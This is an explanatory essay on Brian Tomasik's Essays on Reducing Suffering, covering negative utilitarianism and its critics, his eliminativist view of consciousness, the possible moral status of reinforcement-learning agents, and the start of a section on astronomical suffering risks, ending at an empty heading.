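# Brian Tomasik's Essays on Reducing Suffering and the Early Study of Astronomical Suffering Risks

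## The website and the case for putting suffering first

*Essays on Reducing Suffering* is a website on which the American writer Brian Tomasik, with a few other contributors, works out how someone who puts the prevention of suffering first should act. Its topics include silk, cattle grazing, sewage lagoons, video-game characters, consciousness and arms races in artificial intelligence. Anyone who wants to reduce suffering has to settle what exactly to value, decide which animals and machines can suffer, judge whether the future will hold more suffering, and then choose what to do. The essays cover these four steps, which depend on one another. For example, someone who thinks that happiness easily outweighs pain may welcome a future that Tomasik would try to prevent.

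### Origins of the site

Tomasik began writing philosophy in 2003, when a high-school English teacher assigned weekly journal entries. In his history of the site, he recounts that he sent a collection of entries to friends in summer 2005 and wrote in June 2006 to David Pearce, whose *Hedonistic Imperative* calls for abolishing suffering through biotechnology. Pearce replied asking how he could encourage Tomasik, then 19, to get a website, and soon reserved a domain for him. According to *Brian Tomasik*, an article on the wiki at Kris Yotam's website, Tomasik first published on his site under the pseudonym Alan Dawrst. In 2008 he replaced the site's title, "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism", with the current one, partly because he no longer held the conventional utilitarian view, and in 2014 he moved the site to reducing-suffering.org.

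Some essays began as posts on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. *Three Types of Negative Utilitarianism* (Tomasik, 2013), the source of the classification below, is one of them. Tomasik constantly revises his pages and does not promise to agree with what he wrote even a few months ago. The date on an essay is when he started it, and he may have changed his mind since. For instance, a copy of *Three Types of Negative Utilitarianism* from August 2016 lacks the long passage on vague boundaries in the current version.

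In 2013, after four years as a software engineer at Microsoft, Tomasik helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank on reducing suffering in the long-run future. It changed its name to the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. In 2016, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, writing for the institute, introduced the term "s-risk" for a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Tomasik had already been writing about such risks for years.

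### The argument from extreme pain

Before 2006 Tomasik was, by his own description, an ordinary utilitarian in the manner of Peter Singer. He thought the right act was the one that produced the most happiness minus suffering, and that creating new happy beings was a moral priority. Pearce's writings changed his mind in 2006, as did a friend who felt that no happiness could outweigh extreme suffering. His new position is a form of suffering-focused ethics. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) defines this as an umbrella term for views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering, and describes most of them as pluralistic, meaning that they hold that other things matter too.

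Tomasik opened the site's ethics section with two essays, *On the Seriousness of Suffering* and *The Horror of Suffering*. *The Horror of Suffering* starts from cases, such as surgical patients who wake during the operation, unable to move or call out. In a survey of endoscopists in southern Germany who sedated patients with midazolam, a drug that blocks memory, 98 percent believed that their patients felt pain and later forgot it, and almost half reported that patients screamed.

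Tomasik uses such cases to argue that trade-offs have limits. Animals routinely weigh one good against another. They leave a warm cave to find food, and crabs given electric shocks are less likely to abandon a good shell than a poor one. Tomasik thinks animals lose this ability when pain becomes intense enough. The whole organism is then trying to escape, and no reward could persuade it to stay. He argues that at that moment the suffering really is worse for the organism than all the pleasure it could ever have. Comfortable people cannot recreate this state in their imagination, so Tomasik distrusts them when they say that other benefits could justify torture. He cites Erich "Mancow" Muller, a radio host who underwent waterboarding to show that it was not torture and afterward said that it was.

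If all of this is right, nothing compensates the person *during* the agony. But this doesn't yet show that the agony outweighs everything else for someone choosing between two worlds, because the same person may judge differently an hour earlier or a year later, and somebody has to decide which judgment counts. Tomasik (2015) concedes this in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* He even describes the opposite case, a pleasure so intense that a person feeling it would accept any amount of later suffering to prolong it. He considers it valid, if counterintuitive, to let that moment overrule all the others, but his emotions lead him to side with the moment of torture instead.

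### Four versions of the view

Negative utilitarianism is the family of views on which the right act is, wholly or mainly, the one that minimizes suffering. Tomasik sorts its members by means of three claims that seem plausible one at a time:

- Enough happiness can outweigh a small pain, as when someone accepts mild nausea for extra days with a friend.
- No pain is infinitely worse than any other.
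- No amount of happiness can outweigh a day in hell, by which he means something like drowning in lava with one's capacity for pain intact.

These claims contradict one another. If a day in hell is only *k* times as bad as a bout of nausea, and an amount of happiness *h* outweighs the nausea, then *k* × *h* outweighs the day in hell. The argument assumes, as Tomasik states, that value adds up in proportion to the number of experiences. Dropping the claim that happiness can outweigh small pains leaves pure negative utilitarianism, on which happiness has no positive value. Accepting that one pain can be infinitely worse than another leads to the lexical-threshold version, where suffering above a certain intensity outranks any quantity of milder suffering or of happiness. Dropping the claim that no amount of happiness can outweigh a day in hell leads to negative-leaning utilitarianism, where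 enough happiness can in principle outweigh any suffering, but the amount required is enormous.

The views differ on whether an hour of mild pleasure for each of *N* people could justify an hour of torture for one other person. An ordinary utilitarian says yes if *N* is large enough. A pure negative utilitarian says no for every *N*, even if the torture is replaced by a pinprick. A lexical-threshold utilitarian also says no for every *N* if torture lies above the threshold, but can accept the pinprick. For negative-leaning utilitarianism, Tomasik offers a rough exchange rate in which one minute in a brazen bull, a device for roasting a person alive, might require millions of years of happy life to outweigh it. At one million years per minute, an hour would require 60 million happy years, or one happy hour each for about 526 billion people, before any adjustment for the pleasure being mild.

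Tomasik developed a fourth version, based on consent, in other essays. In this version, happiness can make up for suffering only if the sufferer would agree, at every moment of the suffering, to carry on for the sake of the reward. The torture victim would not agree, so again no *N* suffices. This version is appealing because the threshold is no longer arbitrary but is the point at which a person would press "stop". Tomasik himself points out the awkward consequence that a person who takes a pinprick so that others may enjoy paradise has no selfish reason to consent either, since she gains nothing. To fix this, he asks whether she would consent if she were going to live through all the world's pleasures and pains herself, though he admits that this thought experiment is not quite coherent.

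Thresholds have attracted the most technical criticism. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, an essay addressed to friends drawn to these views, Ord (2013) imagines a long series of pains running from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. Toby Ord, a philosopher prominent in effective altruism (a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good), argues that if no single step makes an infinite difference, the whole series cannot make one. Tomasik has a similar sequence that begins with one day of burning at 1000°C, followed by ten days at 999°C, a hundred at 998°C, and so on down to 10^950 days at 50°C. Each stage seems worse overall than the one before, yet the last consists only of discomfort over an extremely long time.

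Simon Knutsson, a Swedish philosopher, replied that a boundary need not be sharp, just as no single hair separates bald men from men with full heads of hair. Knutsson (2016) also describes a view on which additional happiness adds less and less value and never passes a ceiling, so that no amount of happiness can outweigh a sufficiently bad torture, even though nothing is infinitely bad. Tomasik tests the idea of a boundary by imagining a simulation in which one person is offered a reward for spending a minute in hot water, with a button to stop. The simulation is run at every temperature from 40 to 150 degrees. Each run gives a definite answer, but the answers change with the person's mood or the reward. He concludes that a believer in thresholds would in the end just have to pick one.

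Pure negative utilitarianism has no threshold to defend, but it has trouble with large numbers of small pains. *Reply to Gustafsson*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, describes a case by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson with two possible outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century of bliss followed by a pinprick. In the second, one person is tortured for a century while everyone else has a neutral century. With enough people, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture, so the view favours the torture. The reply argues that ordinary utilitarianism faces analogous cases and worse ones, which may be true but does not make the pure view any easier to accept.

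Tomasik says he does not know which of the three claims to reject, although *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists him among the defenders of lexical thresholds. He thinks the choice hardly matters, because he estimates that, by an ordinary utilitarian's reckoning, humanity's future holds between one and ten times as much expected pleasure as pain, and certainly no more than a thousand times as much. Even on the negative-leaning view, he would want more than a million times as much. This reasoning works for someone with weights like his. But someone who counts suffering five times as heavily as happiness is also suffering-focused, and would judge the future bad at a ratio of one and good at a ratio of ten.

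### Feelings, preferences and moral facts

A utilitarian also has to decide whether to count how experiences feel or whether beings get what they want. Tomasik (2006) argues for counting wants in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, an essay he was still revising in 2017. He starts with an empty universe, in which nothing matters. He then adds one creature, Chris, who cares only about building domino towers, so there is a sense in which building them is the right thing to do in that universe. Next he adds Dorothy, who wants there to be no towers twice as strongly as Chris wants to build them, so her wish gets twice the weight. Extending this to any number of beings gives preference utilitarianism, which Tomasik also likes because it resembles the Golden Rule.

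He weighs this against the case of a pig whose overriding desire is to be tortured, and which still wants it in the midst of agony. Tomasik responds by treating a brain as an electorate. If the pig's emotional centres vote against the pain, but a fault reverses their signal before it reaches the centres that control behaviour, he considers the election rigged and sides with the voters. This brings the two theories closer together, but it also allows a certain "neural authoritarianism", because an outsider could overrule what people say they want by appealing to their neurons. He leans, with evident reluctance, towards idealized preferences, meaning what a being would want if it knew more and had reflected better.

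He has since moved away from that view. In *Does Negative Utilitarianism Override Individual Preferences?*, which cites work from 2022, he writes that he cares more about hedonic experience than about other preferences. The choice makes little difference for the worst suffering, since agony feels terrible and the sufferer desperately wants it to end.

Tomasik accepts this much wavering because he is a moral anti-realist, meaning he thinks there are no moral facts for him to get wrong. He asks the reader to imagine a button that creates one tortured mind and two blissful ones. He finds it obvious that nobody should press it and guesses that at least half of people would agree, though he has no survey to support this. He answers the objection that the blissful minds would be glad to exist by comparing them to beings who live for paperclips. Those beings would be glad of a universe full of paperclips,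 but he feels no duty to provide one. He considers his own preference for preventing suffering an "ideological prejudice" too, but one that feels more right to him.

This makes moral uncertainty harder to explain. The phrase usually means not knowing which moral theory is true, and if none is true, there seems to be nothing to be unsure about. Tomasik responds in *The Horror of Suffering* with several separate reasons for modesty. Other people know things about suffering that he does not, such as whether prolonged nausea is worse than vomiting, and even a strict suffering reducer needs that information. He is also inclined to believe people who say, while in pain, that something was worth it, though he trusts such verdicts less once the pain is over. Most controversially, he gives some weight to moral outlooks he does not share. If nearly everyone still finds a conclusion atrocious after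 hearing the arguments, he takes that as a sign that he would probably reject it too on further reflection.

That is a prediction about his own future motives, and it doesn't require moral facts. But it depends on reflection leading to fairly definite conclusions, which Tomasik doubts elsewhere. He expects different ways of reflecting to produce an almost infinite variety of moral views.

### Ending all life

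R. N. Smart, who named negative utilitarianism in 1958, raised what is still the best-known objection to it. A negative utilitarian ought to favour destroying the world, because that would cause far less suffering than letting everyday life continue. Ord makes the same objection on a smaller scale, arguing that on this view murder would benefit the victim and the best healthcare system would save the fewest lives.

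Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarians have a similar problem, since their theory seems to permit killing everyone painlessly if equally happy people take their place. The parallel is fair but limited, because pure negative utilitarianism would permit the killing even if no one replaced the victims.

Tomasik does not defend the value of continued existence. He writes in the 2015 essay that "Nonexistence is wonderful" and that people who never exist are not sad about it. His reply concerns how suffering reducers should act. *The Horror of Suffering* argues that people who fight fanatically for fringe views generally make things worse, and that suffering reducers should not push policies that most smart people regard as evil even after understanding the case for them. They should instead try to persuade people, and compromise with those who disagree. This is a decent answer to the worry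 that somebody might act on the theory, but the theory still ranks an empty world above ours. A pluralist can avoid that ranking by adding a separate duty not to kill. Tomasik has less room to do this because he reasons as a consequentialist, judging acts by their outcomes.

### Pain that people accept for joy

The argument Ord considers his main one is about people who choose to accept some suffering for the sake of their own happiness. If everyone wanted to accept five units of suffering in exchange for ten units of happiness, the trade would make everyone better off, but a negative utilitarian would have to forbid it. Ord's everyday examples include going to the gym and sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time.

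The examples are less convincing than the principle. As Knutsson notes, a healthy person on a treadmill may not be suffering, and exercise prevents poor sleep and illness later, so the person could be accepting a smaller pain to avoid a larger one. Magnus Vinding makes related points in the Center for Reducing Suffering's 2022 reply, *Point-by-Point Critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. He also disputes Ord's portrayal of negative utilitarianism as lacking support, listing philosophers who accept some moral asymmetry between suffering and happiness.

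Tomasik accepts the caveats and grants Ord the main point. In *Does Negative Utilitarianism Override Individual Preferences?* he says that the trade is fine, perhaps even good, as long as people endorse it the whole way through. But he disputes the idea that a person always has a single wish to respect. Someone might agree to ten minutes of excruciating pain for a later reward, stand by the decision for nine and a half minutes, and spend the last thirty seconds desperately wishing they had never agreed. Any decision an outsider makes will override what the person wants at some point, and strict consent-based negative utilitarianism gives priority to the wish held in those thirty seconds. The strict version also opposes creating 100 people if 99 would be glad to exist and one would wish she did not.

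Carl Shulman, a researcher in the effective altruism community, raised the objection with a darker example. He said that preventing the existence of concentration-camp prisoners who wanted to live, and who would later escape, would be "choosing to be their enemy". Tomasik agrees about any prisoner who was glad to exist throughout. If the prisoner rejected existence at some moments, he thinks the charge loses its force because the prisoner's wishes conflict. He still considers the strict rule too demanding. He thinks a few brief suicidal moods do not spoil an otherwise good life, but more than a fleeting moment of unbearable pain might.

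The consent-based reply is the most persuasive that Tomasik offers, but it means he can no longer say that happiness counts for nothing. It works best for adult humans. A fish in pain presumably does not consider whether its life is worth living overall, and Tomasik suggests that its pain may count as a vote against existence. For most of the animals he worries about, the consent-based view therefore gives almost the same results as the view that Ord attacked.

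### Pleasures that nobody has felt

Shulman also objects that human experience is a biased sample. An animal can lose all its future offspring through one deadly injury, while a single mating gives it only a chance of one more, so evolution made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Minds that are designed don't have to follow that pattern. Shulman argues that if Tomasik had felt pleasure as intense as torture, he would be less inclined to put suffering first.

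In *Is My Suffering Focus a Bias*, Tomasik begins his reply by accepting nearly all of this. He agrees that the intensity of suffering is his strongest reason, that this reason probably comes from the way his brain happens to work, and that feeling such "superhappiness" would probably change his values. But he asks why he should want them to change. He suggests that being happy is largely being motivated to stay in one's present state, so extreme happiness would mostly implant a motive. He compares it to a pill that would make Gandhi want to murder, which Gandhi would refuse to take. He also argues that if an evolutionary origin discredits his intuition, it should also discredit the common feeling that a good future needs variety, since boredom is an adaptation too.

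The comparison with variety is good, but the rest of the argument is hard to reconcile with the case of Mancow Muller. Tomasik treats the experience of bliss as corrupting people's judgment, although in Muller's case he treats the experience of torture as teaching people how bad it is. He does allow that experiences both inform people and change their motives, and that the two effects can't be cleanly separated, but the same should then be true of pain. He mentions that severe esophagitis in his teens may have helped to form his outlook. He ultimately decides the matter out of loyalty to those in agony, and acknowledges that this will not convince most effective altruists.

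Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, takes the point about designed minds further. He argues that if engineers could build matter optimized for pleasure ("hedonium") or for pain ("dolorium"), a joule of energy would produce as much of one as of the other. If so, physics does not favor suffering over pleasure in an advanced civilization, and the balance depends on what its members choose to build.

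Knutsson (2017) replies to the claim about energy. He does not dispute that someone could produce beings with far more intense pleasure and pain than ours. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the Evolutionary Asymmetry Objection* questions whether pleasure is the opposite of pain. Perhaps desires drive animals, and what we call pleasure is relief from those desires.

Tomasik concedes more to Shulman than either does. He compares the two processes part by part and finds that most components of suffering have an opposite counterpart in pleasure. For example, learning to avoid something corresponds to learning to repeat it, and "make it stop" corresponds to "make it continue". Stress hormones have no clear counterpart, but he doubts that they are what makes pain bad. So he accepts that equally intense pleasures are probably possible, and denies only that equal intensity means equal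 moral importance.

Even equal intensity is hard to define. Tomasik imagines a simple program that receives rewards between 0 and 1. If the neutral point is 0.5, a reward of 0.7 is a pleasure that exactly offsets the pain of a reward of 0.3. If the neutral point is 1, the program never feels pleasure. An observer can't tell from the program's behaviour which neutral point is correct.

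## Deciding which animals and programs can suffer, and how much they count

In Tomasik's view, the program has no true neutral point for an observer to find. The observer can learn what the program does, but then has to decide what to call it. Tomasik sets this out in *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, an essay he wrote mostly in 2013. He writes that there is a definite answer to which things have mass but not to which things can suffer, so people have to choose what to count as suffering. This turns the question of who is sentient (able to have experiences such as pain, which for Tomasik means the same as conscious) into one about what we care for.

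### Consciousness as a label

Tomasik usually compares consciousness to tables. Someone who sees a wooden thing with legs holding up plates of food is rightly certain that it is a table, but physics has no category of tables. People apply the word to some arrangements of atoms because it is useful, and no exact point separates a table from a flat rock. Tomasik thinks "conscious" works the same way, except that brains constantly apply the label to themselves, which makes it feel like more than a label.

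Functionalism, one half of this view, defines a mental state by what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. Tomasik borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers in which scientists replace your neurons one at a time with silicon chips that behave identically. If you were unconscious throughout, you would wake up unable to tell whether your brain was made of neurons or silicon, so Tomasik gives both brains equal moral weight. In 2016 he added that this test is slightly inadequate because it relies on already knowing which systems count as "you". He also thinks a machine that looked up every reply in an enormous stored table would probably not be conscious, even if it behaved exactly like a person, because it would never run the right algorithm.

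The other half is eliminativism, the view that "consciousness" names no property beyond the physical processes. In *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014), on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, Tomasik compares the word to *élan vital*, the life force that biologists once used to explain living things and later stopped needing. He avoids the word "consciousness" when he describes a fish suffocating on the deck of a boat. Alarm signals spread through its brain, stress hormones flood its body, it searches for an escape, and its synapses store a lasting memory. He finds this description almost as moving as the thought of a fish in agony.

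Tomasik reconciles functionalism with eliminativism by using functionalism "for ethics, not ontology". Functionalism helps him pick out the processes that resemble his own suffering, but according to eliminativism, there is no deeper fact to check his choice against. For example, people who disagree about whether frogs are conscious may agree about what frog brains do and differ only over which abilities matter. Evidence still has a role, since comparing a frog's brain with a human's requires knowing what happens in both.

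He also concludes that sentience comes in degrees, because a trivial program can pass any simple test for it. A few lines of code could pass a test of self-reflection by checking a variable named "mood" and printing "smile" or "cry". Tomasik doesn't think this program matters much. It lacks the many other abilities that accompany self-reflection in a person, which he calls "bells and whistles", a phrase he takes from Shulman. He thinks removing them one by one lowers a mind's value gradually. Using numbers he says he is making up, he suggests that a dog might count for at least half as much as a human, a chicken at least a quarter, and an insect at least 1/150.

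### The case for reinforcement-learning agents

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, applies this to software that already existed. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by giving it numerical rewards and punishments for its actions. Tomasik argues that sentience comes in degrees, depending on how many welfare-related operations a mind runs and how complex they are. He also argues that present-day RL programs perform simplified versions of important operations in animal brains, and that these operations bear on an agent's welfare, unlike addition, which computers and people also have in common. He concludes that RL programs deserve a very small but nonzero amount of moral consideration.

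The second premise has the most science behind it. In a common form of RL, the program keeps an estimate V of how much future reward each situation will bring. When it moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives a reward r, it computes a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the program's estimate of future reward was 4 in its old situation and is 10 in the new one, and the move itself earned no reward. With γ at 0.9, δ is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. The move turned out better than predicted, so the program raises its estimate for the old situation and becomes more likely to make the same move again.

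Neuroscientists have found that short bursts of dopamine in the midbrain closely track this quantity. In a trained animal, the burst comes when a cue signals food, not when the animal eats. The formula predicts this, because the cue raises the expected value before any reward arrives, while a fully expected reward produces no error. The match is imperfect, however. In *Ethical Issues in Artificial Reinforcement Learning*, a supplement to the paper, Tomasik quotes a review's claim that only a few dopamine neurons produce signals that fit the model.

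The timing of the burst also suggests that dopamine is not pleasure, since the main enjoyment comes from eating the food. Tomasik follows the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues in separating liking, wanting and learning. He tentatively links liking to the reward r when the brain broadcasts it widely, learning to δ, and wanting to the resulting inclinations to act. One can occur without another, as when addicts crave a drug they no longer enjoy.

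This makes the third premise weaker than the second. The striking parallel between brains and programs concerns δ, which Tomasik himself says is not where pleasure and pain lie. In a simple program, the counterpart of liking is an incoming number that changes other numbers. Tomasik suggests elsewhere that pleasure in a brain may require a good deal of "hedonic work", all the processing that turns a signal into a feeling.

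Tomasik argues that even simple programs meet the criteria of the main theories of consciousness to a small degree. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its parts at once. He imagines a robot with sensors for light, temperature and energy, which broadcasts whichever reading is furthest from its usual level, adjusts its behavior, and can later report what happened. The robot fits the outline of the theory, and he considers it marginally sentient, but most people would probably take it as evidence against the theory.

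### When is a reward a punishment?

One of the supplement's examples is a program that learns to balance a pole. Its reward is 0 while the pole is nearly upright, −1 for a tilt and −1,000 when the pole falls too far, so it is never positive. The program goes through hundreds of rounds in a few seconds on a student's computer. Tomasik writes that it would be a moral outrage if a scientist treated an animal this way.

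But it may not matter whether a reward is negative. Suppose a run lasts exactly three steps. Balancing well earns rewards of 0, −1 and −1, for a total of −2. Balancing badly earns −1, −1 and −1,000, for a total of −1,002. If we add 1,001 to every reward, the good run earns 1,001, 1,000 and 1,000, for a total of 3,001, and the bad run earns 1,000, 1,000 and 1, for a total of 2,001. The good run still scores 1,000 points more, so the best actions are the same, although every punishment has become a reward. Tomasik finds it absurd that this could turn suffering into happiness.

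The result depends on the run having a fixed length. If the program can switch itself off and score 0 from then on, the constant added to each reward matters, because the program collects it more times in a longer run. Under the original rewards even the good run totals −2, so switching off at the start is better. Under the shifted rewards, staying on is worth 3,001. This suggests defining an experience as bad if the agent would rather have no experience at all. Tomasik thinks this definition gives too much weight to whether a lifespan is fixed. Pain and pleasure would still feel different to him if he knew exactly when he would die, and a simple program has no concept of death.

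Tomasik prefers to say that agents seek good experiences and avoid bad ones, but he asks whether a pole-balancing program is seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one. For animals, the question may have an answer, because their brains seem to use partly separate systems for approach and avoidance. In the supplement, he says that the puzzle doesn't trouble him much. A tree stump is a table if you lay a cloth on it and a chair if you sit on it, and a waterfall is not much of either. Similarly, a simple RL agent may not fit "happy" or "suffering" very well.

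That is consistent with his theory, but it undermines some of his advice. The paper recommends training programs with rewards instead of punishments, and a programmer could comply just by adding a constant to every reward signal. Tomasik recognizes the problem and concludes, more cautiously, that people should hesitate before running vast numbers of RL programs even if all the rewards are positive.

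### One laptop, one insect

Tomasik estimates how much these programs matter by comparing them with fruit flies. A fly has about 100,000 neurons, 200 of which contain dopamine, and it can learn from reward and punishment. He guesses that a fly matters thousands of times more than an RL program per learning update, and says he made this number up. But a computer can run thousands of updates in the time a fly takes for one. These two factors roughly cancel, so the RL programs on one graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect.

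Tomasik measured the speed by timing a small program on his own laptop, which ran at about 18,000 updates a second, but no such measurement supports the moral factor. If that factor were a million instead of a few thousand, the laptop would count for a small fraction as much as a fly. Either way, his practical conclusion that insect welfare was vastly more important holds, at least for 2014, because the world contained roughly ten billion billion insects and far fewer students of AI.

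He nevertheless proposes treating RL research somewhat like animal research, which has long had a rule of "replace, reduce, refine". Researchers could replace RL with methods that look less like emotional learning, reduce the number of agents, and refine the algorithms, for instance by not connecting them to higher cognitive and emotional faculties.

Tomasik remarks in the paper that an organization with a name like People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners would struggle to raise money by pointing to a faceless algorithm. A group of that name soon appeared, and it was most active in 2014 and 2015. The EA Forum's article *People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners* credits Tomasik's paper as the inspiration and lists Daniel Filan, Buck Shlegeris, Jan Leike and Mayank Daswani among the founders. They were students of the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, according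 to a reply to matthew.vandermerwe's forum question *What ever happened to PETRL?* (2019). The group interviewed Tomasik, who links to the interview from his site. It also supported a 2015 paper in which Daswani and Leike define an RL agent's happiness as its prediction error, δ, whereas Tomasik had located pleasure in the reward, r.

### Subroutines, game characters and physics

A suffering subroutine is a part of a larger computation that works enough like pain in animal brains to count as suffering. Tomasik uses the idea to answer the objection to the RL paper that human brains contain many subsystems at least as complex as an RL program, and people don't experience them as conscious. He says the subsystems may be conscious "to themselves", but their activity has too little influence on the parts of your brain that speak and remember for you to notice. You don't perceive Tomasik's consciousness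 directly for much the same reason. The patients on midazolam, who screamed and later forgot, show that pain can matter without leaving a memory.

But they were whole people with working brains, so the case only partly supports him. He also takes a different view in one section of *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, where he argues that non-conscious algorithms don't matter, so engineers could replace the brain's method of recognizing objects with another without moral loss. Later in the essay, he admits that he can't say where the non-conscious parts end. If subroutines do count, most machine suffering could occur in industrial software that nobody sees, and a civilization spread across the galaxy could run astronomical numbers of these subroutines.

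The same reasoning applies to video games. The RL paper cites a shooting game whose designers gave a computer-controlled character a penalty of 1.0 for being killed and 0.000002 for being wounded, so one death equaled 500,000 wounds. Tomasik suggests that studios could train characters before release and then switch off the learning. He doubts that this would remove the concern entirely, because Parkinson's disease impairs reward learning and people don't care less about patients who have it. Most game characters follow fixed rules without learning, but they still pursue goals, and he thinks sufficiently complex ones probably matter too.

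If having goals is enough for a system to count, it is hard to exclude even very simple systems. Route planners and translation programs optimize something. A protein folds in a way that minimizes energy, and physicists describe a particle's path as one that minimizes a quantity called action. Tomasik accepts this implication in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014). If consciousness is intrinsic to computation and every physical process is a computation, the result is "a kind of panpsychism", the view that everything is to some degree conscious.

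Many readers will take this as a refutation of his theory. Tomasik replies that the weight of such processes can be extremely small, and that each person may set it at zero. But the universe contains so many particles that even a tiny weight on each could outweigh all the animals. Letting people set the weight at zero answers the objection better, but it makes concern for physics optional under his theory.

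A better objection is that a concept can have blurred edges and still not apply to everything. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik* (2016), notes from a discussion with the researcher Luke Muehlhauser about which beings deserve moral concern, discusses a version of this objection under the name "pan-everythingism". If everything is slightly conscious, then by the same reasoning everything is slightly a table. Tomasik's waterfall is hardly a table, and an electron could be just as poor an example of a mind. Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, agrees that nobody can definitively rule out suffering in bacteria or simple physics, but argues that there are reasons to doubt it. The gradual change from humans down to insects shows that any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary, but some things may still be unable to suffer at all.

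### Brain size and the two envelopes

Comparing animals that clearly feel pain still requires deciding whether a large brain counts for more than a small one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a brain made of wires, with an insulator sliding down the middle of each wire until two separate currents run side by side, performing the same computation. Bostrom thinks this changes something important, though many people think it changes nothing for the brain. Tomasik allows that there may now be two minds, since no law conserves the amount of consciousness. By that reasoning, thicker wires might contain more experience even without being split.

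The size of an agent's reward numbers isn't enough to determine how much it has at stake. Suppose one agent's rewards run from −10 to 2 and another's run from −1 to 0.2. Multiplying all of the second agent's rewards by 1,000 would give it the larger range, from −1,000 to 200, without changing its behavior. Tomasik is therefore wary of assuming that bigger brains matter more. "To the small brain, it is the whole world," he writes. One possible objective difference he sees is that a bigger brain may be able to register more distinct levels of reward.

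Someone unsure which of these views is right might try to average them. Suppose, for illustration, there is a 50% chance that an insect matters as much as a human and a 50% chance that it matters a thousandth as much.

- With the human as the unit, an insect is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.5005 humans.
- With the insect as the unit, a human is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 500.5 insects.

The first line makes an insect worth about half a human, and the second about one five-hundredth. Both lines use the same beliefs, but their answers differ by a factor of 250. Tomasik calls this a two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle about two envelopes, one holding twice as much money as the other, in which similar averaging seems to favor swapping whichever one you hold. In that puzzle, dollars provide a common scale. Here, each line holds one being's value fixed and lets the other's vary. If Tomasik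 is right that there is no objective way to compare welfare between minds, facts about the brains can't settle which value to hold fixed, even though any calculation that multiplies a moral weight by a number of insects depends on that choice.

### Is consciousness a fact?

The philosopher Steve Torrance rejects this approach. In a passage that the RL paper quotes, he grants that one could make "conscious" depend on an observer's moral attitude, but objects that "surely my own consciousness is a matter of objective fact, known to me". In his view, someone who denied it would be mistaken, not just making a different moral decision. Magnus Vinding makes the same point in *Consciousness Realism*, where he names Tomasik as a friend who disagrees. He argues that no outsider's interpretation can change what torture is like for the victim.

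Tomasik first replies that the certainty itself comes from a brain and could be an error. A computer shows its user a folder in place of the complicated activity on its disk, and a brain may present its own workings in a similarly simplified form. He then grants Torrance the privileged fact and asks what follows from it. If "conscious" means "this very experience", the word applies to no one else, because no other brain is in exactly the same state. If it means "something relevantly like this experience", we have to decide which similarities are relevant, which again means comparing traits with no sharp boundary.

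The second reply works for insects and programs, but it doesn't refute Torrance's view of his own case. Someone can also hold that other minds contain equally definite facts that are hard to discover. Tomasik suggests that such people could give an RL program a small probability of being conscious instead of a small degree of consciousness, which should lead them to similar conclusions for now. He concedes that the two approaches could diverge later if science established that such programs feel nothing.

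In 2017 Michael Edward Johnson, who works on theories of consciousness, made a related criticism of the Foundational Research Institute. He argued that an organization devoted to reducing suffering needs a testable definition of it, and that functionalism can't supply one because there is no agreed rule for determining which computations a physical object is performing. The philosopher John Searle had earlier claimed that the molecules in his wall were running a word processor under some interpretation, and by the same method one could interpret a brain in agony as blissful.

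Tomasik had already answered this in *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, where he gives each interpretation less weight the more contrived it is. It is much simpler to say that a game character fleeing from bullets is trying not to get shot than that it wants to savor them one at a time, a thought that nothing in its code computes. This approach handles the wall, but it works less well for the pole-balancing program, where "seeking" and "avoiding" are about equally simple. Tomasik also admits that our sense of what is simple may reflect our own circumstances. Johnson is right that this gives researchers no way to measure suffering, but Tomasik replies that there is no such quantity to measure.

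Later writers have taken both sides of the dispute. Anthis's *Consciousness Semanticism* (2022) defends another eliminativist theory, arguing that the usual definitions of consciousness are too vague for "Is this entity conscious?" to have a precise answer. *No ghost in the machine*, an essay on AI welfare, draws the same comparison with biological life as Tomasik and predicts that science will solve some questions about machine consciousness and dissolve the rest.

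Companies now use RL in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots, much as Tomasik expected when he predicted that industry would run most RL. His premises are awkward to apply to these systems. They have far more features than a pole balancer, including fluent talk about feelings, which they learned from human writing. Once training ends, a model whose settings no longer change receives no rewards, so it resembles the game character with its learning switched off.

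In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen separates whether an AI is conscious from whether consciousness alone would give it moral standing. Tomasik can't separate the two questions as cleanly, because he thinks calling a system conscious is already partly a decision to care about it.

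## Judging whether space colonization and AI would increase suffering

Insects and subroutines could be numerous enough to decide the balance of suffering in the far future, even if each mind counts for very little. Tomasik (2011) argues in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that expansion into space would probably increase suffering, even if humans stayed in control and meant well.

### Where the suffering would come from

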